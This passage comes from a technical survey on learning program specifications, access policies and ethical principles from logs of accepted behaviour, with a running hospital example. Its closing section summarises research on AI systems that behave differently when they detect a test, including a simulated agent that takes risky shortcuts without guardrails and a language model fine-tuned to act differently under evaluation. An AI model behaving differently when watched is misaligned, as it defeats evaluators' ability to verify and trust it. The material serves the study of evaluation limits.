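The basic system recovered specifications for about one-third of the modules, with high precision and recall. Cohen reports that including sets of alternatives and the weaker rules about dependence raised the share to nearly two-thirds, with perfect recall and precision above 60%. Accepting lower precision for wider coverage is reasonable when a programmer will read the results and can discard the wrong ones, but it would be a bad choice for a hospital that enforced every rule the system returned.

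Cohen wanted to describe what the program does, so if a routine copies the wrong column, a correct description has to include that mistake. The specifications leave out the routines' error handling and the checks they make before updating data. Traces of successfully produced rows don't contain these parts, which would matter most to a hospital that wanted to know what the software won't do.

### Conditions that held in every test run

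An invariant is a condition that always holds at a given point in a program, for example that an index never exceeds the length of a list. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues infer invariants from test runs in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999). Their tool, later known as Daikon, records the values of variables when a procedure starts and ends, and at the start of each pass through a loop. It begins with many possible conditions, such as "x is less than y" or "the list is sorted", and discards a condition as soon as a run violates it. Valiant's learner for k-CNF rules also works by elimination.

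Ernst and colleagues first tried the tool on programs from a textbook that states their invariants formally. It found all the invariants stated in two chapters. For a program that adds up the numbers in a list, it also found that the length variable equals the list's actual length. The program needs this condition to work correctly, but the textbook's formal invariants omit it.

The tool also reported conditions that came from the choice of test inputs rather than from the program. The test lists had between 7 and 13 elements, with values from −100 to 100, and the output included "the length is between 7 and 13". When Ernst and colleagues drew the lengths and values from more spread-out distributions for the same program, the output was almost exactly the textbook's list. The extra conditions can still be useful to somebody who wants to know what the tests covered.

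A statistical filter removes some of these coincidences. Suppose the observed values of a variable lie in a range of r integers that includes 0, but the variable is never 0 in v observations. If all values in the range are equally likely, the probability of this is

```
(1 − 1/r)ᵛ
```

The tool reports "never 0" only if this probability is below a threshold, which was 1% in the example.

The filter requires independent observations. In the list-adding program, the tool reported at the start of the loop that the first element of the list is never 0. The range contained 196 integers and the tool had 1,107 observations, so the probability of never seeing 0 by chance was about 0.3%. But these observations came from only 100 lists, because the tool recorded the same first element on every pass through the loop. With 100 observations, the probability is 60%, and the tool would not have reported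 the condition. Ernst and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to fix it. Hospital logs can have the same defect. A hundred reports sent to one nurse during one patient's stay are much weaker evidence about the policy than a hundred reports about different patients.

The tool was also useful on a program without any stated invariants, 563 lines of undocumented code for replacing text. Ernst and colleagues were studying a loop that runs only if one index is smaller than another. The tool reported that the first index was smaller than or equal to the second, so the program had skipped the loop in some runs. They looked up those runs and found that an index had gone past the end of an array, an error that the program never reported. The loop ran in all other cases, so only the faulty runs had weakened the invariant from "smaller than" to "smaller than or equal to". Somebody who had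 adopted the weaker invariant as the specification would have accepted the faulty runs as correct.

### When the observed programs contain the bug

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced a method for learning the rules for using a programming interface, a set of operations that one piece of software offers to others. The method was designed for programs with errors, and it assumes that working programs mostly use the interface correctly. The project page, *Specification Mining*, states this assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

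One of their examples is a server that communicates over a network. It should create a socket (an endpoint for communication), prepare it, accept connections, read and write data on each connection, and close everything at the end. In a recorded run, the sockets are just numbers. The miner then proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds the operations that use a number returned by an earlier operation.
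2. It cuts the recording into short groups of operations that depend on one another.
3. It replaces the numbers with shared names, such as x for the listening socket and y for a connection.
4. It learns a finite automaton from the renamed groups and deletes the transitions that a typical run is unlikely to use.

The shared names express coreference, as in a ψ-term. Connections 8 and 10 both become y, and the automaton requires the program to close the same y that it opened.

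Because Gold's theorem rules out learning every finite automaton from correct runs alone, Ammons and colleagues took a probabilistic approach. Efficient learning is impossible in general with that approach too, so they settled for a method that usually produces short specifications but comes with no guarantee.

Deleting rare transitions protects the rule from rare mistakes, like the clerk's misdirected x-ray in the hospital log. But a frequency limit also deletes correct behavior that is rare, and keeps mistakes that most programs share. In the experiment described below, an expert decided which of the 27 states in an automaton belonged in the specification, without seeing the miner's selection. The expert kept one state that a run had only a 5% chance of reaching and deleted another with a 20% chance, which no frequency limit could have done.

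The experiment used programs for X11, a windowing system. According to the X11 manual, a program that claims ownership of the current selection, for example to copy text, must pass on the time of the event that triggered the claim. This rule is another coreference condition. When Ammons and colleagues trained the miner on recordings from all the programs, it failed to find the rule because several programs violated it.

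They then added the programs one at a time. The miner learned a rule from the first recording, and the expert checked it. Each later recording that satisfied the current rule went straight into the training data. If a recording violated the rule, the expert decided whether to include it.

| What happened | Programs |
|---|---|
| The expert accepted it as the starting point | 1 |
| It satisfied the mined rule | 4 |
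| It violated the mined rule because the rule was still too narrow | 6 |
| It violated the rule because of a bug | 2 |
| It violated the rule harmlessly | 3 |

The final automaton had six states and closely matched the rule in the manual. The match is less impressive because the expert had used that rule to decide which recordings to exclude. The miner inferred the form of the rule, but from examples already sorted into correct and incorrect. The expert looked at 12 of the 16 recordings, so the miner saved only a modest amount of labor, although the mined rule showed which parts of a recording needed attention.

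The three harmless violations came from programs that used the selection mechanism to exchange their own messages instead of to cut and paste. Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual's rule does not apply to every program and that the manual should explain this. When a program violates a mined rule, the fault may be in the rule, the program or the manual, and the recordings alone can't show which.

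Mistakes of this kind were still a problem ten years later. Gabel and Su (2012) wrote in *Testing Mined Specifications* that mining tools commonly infer false specifications, because generalizing from observed cases is not logically sound.

Formal verification can catch some of these errors. A verifier covers all possible runs of a program, so it can refute a condition that held only by chance in the recorded ones. Yang and Sergey checked their learned descriptions of data structures this way. But a successful verification shows only that the program satisfies the rule, so a rule that allows open sockets will pass if the program always leaves its sockets open.

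### Permissions that nobody uses

Access control is the closest of these applications to the hospital example. An organization's access policy determines which employees may use which resources. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, writes that large organizations manage thousands of permissions for thousands of users by hand, and that mistakes are common. Employees usually notice quickly when they lack a permission they need, but they are less likely to report having one they shouldn't, and some may exploit it. Complaints therefore tend to correct a policy that is too strict but not one that is too permissive, and a learner with only accepted outputs has the same one-sided feedback.

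Policy miners try to compute a better policy from the log of requests. Cotrini Jimenez illustrates the problem with a small company that has a trading department and a technology department. Employees should have exactly the permissions labeled with their own department, a rule of the same form as the hospital's same-patient condition. The company has implemented the rule incorrectly, so Bob has a permission from the other department and Charlie lacks one from his own.

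The access log records refusals as well as accepted requests, which should make learning easier. But both reflect the policy the company implemented, not the one it intended. If Bob and Charlie both use the system, the log will contain a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal. A learner that can only compare labels may still find the intended rule, because it fits everybody else, and the rule's disagreements with the log would reveal the two mistakes. A learner that can name individual employees could reproduce both mistakes. If the company had given the wrong permission to the whole technology department, even the first learner would probably treat the mistake as policy.

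Most logs also contain only a small fraction of the possible requests, which makes over-permissive rules hard to detect. Suppose the hospital's log contains 24 accepted requests and 6 refused ones, and the patients didn't match in any of the refused requests. The rule that also lets clinicians receive invoices then fits all 30 entries as well as the intended rule does.

We can divide the broader rule into parts and count the accepted requests in each, but a count of zero doesn't show whether the requests are forbidden or are allowed and were never made. The part that lets clinicians receive invoices permits 20 requests, and none of them is in the log, which suggests that the rule may be too broad. But if surgeons had never asked for prescriptions, the log would also contain none of the 10 requests which that part of the rule permits, even though the hospital allows them all.

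Cotrini Jimenez developed Rhapsody, an algorithm that finds exactly the rules in a log that are significant, reliable and succinct. He shows that the other miners for attribute-based policies don't guarantee this. A later method, Unicorn, can build miners for many policy languages, including one with restrictions on time and place, and its miner for attribute-based rules outperformed Rhapsody. A guarantee like Rhapsody's ensures that the search finds every rule that meets the criteria, but not that the people who set up the policy wanted those rules.

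Both methods treat a request that occurs a thousand times like one that occurs once, because the available data didn't include frequencies. This prevents a few busy employees from dominating the result. It also means neither method can use rarity as a sign of error, although Ammons and colleagues did.

Many organizations want to mine a tighter policy than their existing one, so that employees have only the permissions they need. An unused permission is then a candidate for removal even if somebody granted it deliberately. Hospitals have good reason to want such a policy. Cotrini Jimenez cites a 2018 report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which 54% of data breaches in healthcare involved insiders. But removing unused permissions is risky because some are needed only in rare situations. If a surgeon needs access to another ward's prescriptions once every two years, a policy mined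 from one year's log may block the request in an emergency.

A hospital could measure part of this risk by mining a policy from eleven months of its log and testing it on the twelfth. The test would show how many ordinary requests the policy blocks, and therefore whether staff could work with it. It would reveal little about the forbidden requests that the policy permits, since few people may have tried to make them. To find those, the hospital would have to ask somebody about cases that are not in the log.

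Even then, the answers may not reflect what anyone intended beforehand. The X11 manual was apparently written without considering programs that used the selection mechanism to exchange messages. Likewise, a records officer who is asked whether nurses may see invoices might be considering the question for the first time. The answer would then be a useful addition to the hospital's policy, but the learner could not have recovered it from the log, because nobody had yet decided.

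## Values and norms inferred from accepted behaviour

A permission separates allowed outputs from forbidden ones, while a value ranks outputs, so a system with several values also needs an order of priority for when they conflict. Values are hard to recover from a log because people rarely state them as rules, and behaviour that fits one value often fits others too. For example, a surgeon who won't discuss a patient in the elevator may care about privacy or may be in a hurry.

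### Ethical principles from pairs of actions

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that uses ILP to learn ethical principles from cases on which ethicists agree. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), two related programs use the same method to learn when one action is preferable to another, MedEthEx in medicine and EthEl in care for the elderly.

GenEth describes an action by a list of integers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it. Each example compares two actions, and the program stores the numbers for the better action minus the numbers for the worse one.

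One set of examples concerns whether a car's automatic system should take control from the driver. Suppose the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. For respecting the driver's autonomy, taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver in control scores +1. The two actions score the same on the other duties. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the difference is +2 for autonomy and 0 for the other duties.

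| Situation | Better action | Avoiding collisions | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
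| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver speeds heavily for no visible reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

A principle is a list of alternatives, each of which sets minimum differences for some duties. From the six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if

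```
lane ≥ 1
or collisions ≥ 1
or harm ≥ 1
or (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1)
or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1)
```

The fourth line, for example, favors stopping a driver from speeding unless that would put people in more danger.

### What the contrasting cases add

GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest value, which makes any action preferable to any other. This principle covers all six cases, so a program that only had to cover them could stop there. GenEth therefore reverses each case by subtracting the better action's numbers from the worse one's. It then raises the minimums until the principle covers none of the reversed cases.

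The first case reversed has −2 for autonomy, so a minimum of −1 excludes it. But covering the second case requires allowing −2. No single set of minimums covers both cases without also covering the first case reversed, so GenEth adds a second set as an alternative.

These rejections are safer than those from the closed-world assumption, because if the ethicist is right that one action is better than another, the reverse judgment must be wrong. But the method only works if each example includes an alternative, and the entries in the hospital log don't include one.

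Without the reversed cases, a cautious learner could take the lowest number in each column of the table as its minimum. This would be the narrowest single alternative that covers the six cases, and it would correctly reject five of the six reversed cases. But it would accept the first one, and so allow taking control from a driver who is moving safely into a clear lane. That reversed case shows that the principle needs more than one alternative. Accepted outputs alone couldn't show this, just as they couldn't for the hospital policy with two clauses.

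Contrasting cases can also show that the vocabulary is missing a term. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or use a wider range of degrees. Accepted outputs never contradict one another, so a hospital log that omits the patients would not show that anything was missing.

### Values that fit the same six cases

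Even with the contrasting cases, the examples do not settle some important choices. Suppose the car can avoid a crash only by leaving its lane. Swerving has a difference of +2 for avoiding collisions and −2 for staying in the lane. The second line of the learned principle ranks swerving higher, but the first ranks staying in the lane higher, so the principle treats the two actions as equal.

A weighted sum of the duties, similar to the penalties of weak constraints, also fits all six cases. With a weight of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for everything else, the better action in each case has the higher total, but staying in the lane and crashing scores higher than swerving. Raising the weight for collisions from 1 to 3 leaves the six verdicts unchanged but makes swerving score higher. Anderson and Anderson reject linear weights because they proved in earlier work that such weights can't capture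 how duties interact, but these six cases don't rule them out. An ethicist would have to judge a case like the swerve to decide between the three sets of values.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%). About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. One of the ethicists had worked on the project and matched the program on every question; without that ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112 (85%). On every question, most of the ethicists gave the program's answer. Agreement was lowest on whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment.

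These figures provide little evidence about learning values from behavior, because the ethicists had already chosen the duties and assigned the numbers. The lists of numbers also contain no shared variables, which some ethical principles need, although Anderson and Anderson argue otherwise. For example, a patient may refuse treatment for herself but not for the patient in the next bed, and that rule depends on whether the person refusing treatment is also the person receiving it. A designer would have to add a number for this by hand, like the "same patient?" column in the hospital's attribute table.

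*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes agents that use such principles to choose their next action. An overly broad principle would then affect what the agent does, even in situations no ethicist considered.

### Paths that a demonstrator never takes

Norms can also be inferred from a recording of somebody pursuing a known goal. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward function, a numerical measure of what the person is trying to achieve. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the reward is known and instead infers constraints, which forbid certain places, actions or features of the environment.

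The basic idea is that a person who avoids an attractive option probably had a reason. As Scobee and Sastry explain, an earlier method by Chou and colleagues looks for paths with a higher reward than the demonstrated ones and infers that something on them must be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry add a way to rank the possible constraints. They assume that the demonstrator usually chooses good paths but sometimes chooses worse ones, with probability

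```
P(path | C) = e^R(path) / Z(C)    if the constraints C allow the path
            = 0                   otherwise
```

where R is the reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C allows. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible from the paths that nobody took, without removing any path that somebody did take.

Suppose a hospital porter carries records from a ward to the laboratory, and the reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes.

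| Route | Minutes | Expected share of trips if nothing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Through the waiting room | 1 | 72% |
| Along the corridor | 2 | 27% |
| Through the garden | 5 | 1% |

The porter takes the corridor on all ten recorded trips and never goes through the waiting room or the garden. A rule forbidding the waiting room would make this log about 355,000 times more probable, so the log is strong evidence for that rule. A rule forbidding only the garden would make it just 1.14 times more probable, because the porter would hardly ever have gone that way even without the rule.

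This is the same calculation as in Muggleton's score, except that the reward supplies the distribution that Muggleton's learner had to know or estimate.

Forbidding the garden as well would raise the probability a little further. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner can choose any set of constraints, the best set always forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Their program therefore adds one simple constraint at a time and stops when the next one improves the fit too little. With the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, it would forbid the waiting room, for a gain of 1.28 nats per trip, but not the garden, because forbidding that too would gain only another 0.05.

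### Forbidden or merely costly

The inference about the waiting room depends on it being the quickest route. Suppose patients there always stop the porter with questions, so that the trip takes six minutes. A porter who was free to use the waiting room would then do so on only 1.7% of trips and would avoid it ten times in a row 84% of the time. The same log would no longer be good evidence of a prohibition, and a learner that still assumed the trip took one minute would wrongly infer one.

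The method therefore assumes that the learner knows the reward, knows how closely the demonstrator pursues it, and sees only demonstrations that respect the constraint. If the porter crosses the waiting room in even one demonstration, the method can no longer infer a rule against it. Scobee and Sastry mention rules that people sometimes break as future work.

In the first experiment, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the program recovered forbidden places, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. False constraints became more common when the program had fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold for adding constraints.

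The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three false ones. Scobee and Sastry had learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Behaviour without the constraint is harder to record when the constraint is a social norm, since a hospital, for example, can't easily observe how its nurses would behave if confidentiality didn't matter to them.

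Later work keeps the basic formulation. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes their objective with a penalty for the size of the constraint set. The penalty limits needless prohibitions, just as Muggleton's penalty for long rules limits memorization, but it can't correct a mistaken reward.

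### Written principles from preferred answers

For language models, the usual data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A constitution is a list of written principles for making such choices, for example "select the more polite answer". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe a method, ICAI, that works backwards from the choices to a constitution:

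1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program keeps the principles whose votes agree best with the labels, provided that they apply often enough.

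Both answers in a preference pair may be acceptable, or both may be forbidden, so the less preferred answer isn't necessarily a rejected output in the earlier sense. A constitution learned from such pairs can therefore rank answers without specifying which ones a system may give.

Findeis and colleagues first used artificial data with three known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, and ten pairs for each. The resulting constitutions often matched the known principles closely. The preferred texts alone would not have distinguished a preference for cats from a preference for pets or animals. The rejected text about dogs rules out both broader explanations.

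They also reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as better. This shows how much a constitution contributes beyond what the model already prefers. On unseen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default and 66% when it used constitutions derived from 65 pairs. With 324 training pairs, agreement was 34% by default and 61% with constitutions. On the original labels, the constitutions roughly matched the model's default performance, so high agreement there doesn't show that the model needed them.

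ICAI needs both answers to test a principle, so there are no directly comparable figures for learning from accepted answers alone. One result shows the value of comparing the two. When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing and filtering, the constitutions did no better than guessing on reversed labels, even though the model was given both answers when it proposed the principles. A learner given only preferred answers would have to compare them with its own guesses at the alternatives. A language model could generate those alternatives, but they would reflect the model's tendencies, much as random requests generated from a hospital log reflect the assistant's.

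A principle can predict choices without being the reason for them. For example, Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favoring overly long answers applied to 97% of pairs in Chatbot Arena, a collection of public votes, and predicted 57% of those choices correctly. The voters may have liked length itself, or longer answers may have contained more useful information. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice can rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. It also distinguishes between principles that come from experience with a particular model and those that express broader concerns about what a model might do. A log of answers contains little evidence of concerns about behavior that has not yet occurred.

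### Different constitutions with the same score

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI with two language models on PRISM, a collection of preferences from conversations that often involve social and ethical questions. The constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat reproduced 65.7% of the choices in the test data, and the one from GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. DeepSeek's constitution had principles about understanding the user's concern and considering relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's had principles about inviting elaboration and giving practical advice on cash flow.

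Because Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs for their close scores, the runs show that such ties occur but not how common they are. Equal scores also don't imply similar judgments, since the two constitutions could disagree on as many as 68% of the choices if they made their mistakes on different pairs.

Even a fixed constitution does not determine which choice to make when its principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote of the individual principles. Averaged over three datasets and six language models, the two agreed on 73.4% of choices. After the researchers filtered the principles and rewrote the weaker ones using examples of their successes and failures, agreement rose to 78.4%, but the language model's accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. The revisions therefore removed some of the ambiguity but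 did not help the principles explain many more of the choices.

The meaning of a single principle also depends on which model applies it. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same answer 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so random variation accounts for much of the disagreement but not all of it. A list of written principles therefore specifies a definite set of permitted outputs only when combined with the model that interprets it and a procedure for settling conflicts.

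### Values as typed rules

Logical rules would remove this last ambiguity, since a program can check a ψ-term in only one way. Suppose a chat assistant serves a whole family, and two accepted outputs are telling Ann her own test result and telling Ben his own diagnosis. Their least general generalization (lgg), in a suitable hierarchy, is

```
disclosure(fact ⇒ health_fact(about ⇒ P : person),
           to   ⇒ P)
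```

This permits the assistant to tell people health facts about themselves. The shared variable expresses a confidentiality norm that a list of numbers like GenEth's can't express directly.

GenEth, ICAI and the variants that Clifford and colleagues tested don't represent principles as ψ-terms or use a typed ILP learner. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes the closest related system, which evaluates the ethics of customer-service conversations. Companies' codes of ethics name abstract principles such as honesty and confidentiality, and the system uses ILP to learn more detailed rules for applying them, expressed in answer set programming.

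The main difficulty for a ψ-term learner would be turning free text into records. A person, or more likely a language model, would have to decide that "your results" and "Ann" refer to the same person, so the ambiguity would move from applying the rule to describing the output. If the annotator had an independent 1% chance of missing that link in each record, the lgg of 100 accepted outputs would keep the shared variable only 37% of the time. Clifford and colleagues measured disagreement about a different judgment (which answer a principle favors), but their results suggest that a 1% error rate would be hard to achieve for anything that requires interpretation.

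### Normative indistinguishability

Better records still can't separate two sets of values that lead to the same recorded behavior. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this for tests of AI systems. An alignment hypothesis, in the paper's terms, determines how a system behaves in every possible interaction, for example through its objectives or constraints. The theorem has three assumptions:

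- The evaluator observes behavior in only a finite set of interactions.
- The system may respond to signs that it is in a test.
- At least two hypotheses produce the same behavior throughout the tested range and different behavior elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to that range can tell the two hypotheses apart. Every observable interaction has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every possible set of test results does too. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. It is a case of the observational equivalence that made night-shift logs uninformative about surgeons.

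The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because that assumption already states that two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks. The second assumption isn't needed for the proof, but it explains how the third could be true of a system that performs well in tests. The theorem is therefore most useful for stating what evaluators would have to rule out.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. During tests, the bridge always has guardrails. One agent always takes the safe path, while the other takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. A few test runs without guardrails would have revealed this difference, whereas more runs with them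 would not have.

Restricting the candidates would weaken the result. If no candidate could make its behavior depend on guardrails, the safe runs would count against the risky agent's values. Santos-Grueiro argues against assuming that training favors simple systems without such conditions, because ordinary fine-tuning produced a small language model that behaved differently when told it was being evaluated. But he trained the model to do this, so the experiment shows that such systems are possible, not that they are likely to arise by accident.

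Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize. Suppose the system is equally likely beforehand to be in a test or in use, and let I be the information, in nats, that its observations give about which it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. That could still be far too much for a hospital, since an assistant could misdirect no documents in tests and one in twenty in use without exceeding the limit.

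Another option is to record a system's internal states as well as its behavior. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, so these records could distinguish hypotheses that the answers can't. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting internal states are reliable enough to verify a system's values. An evaluator would also need to know which internal differences correspond to different behavior outside the test.
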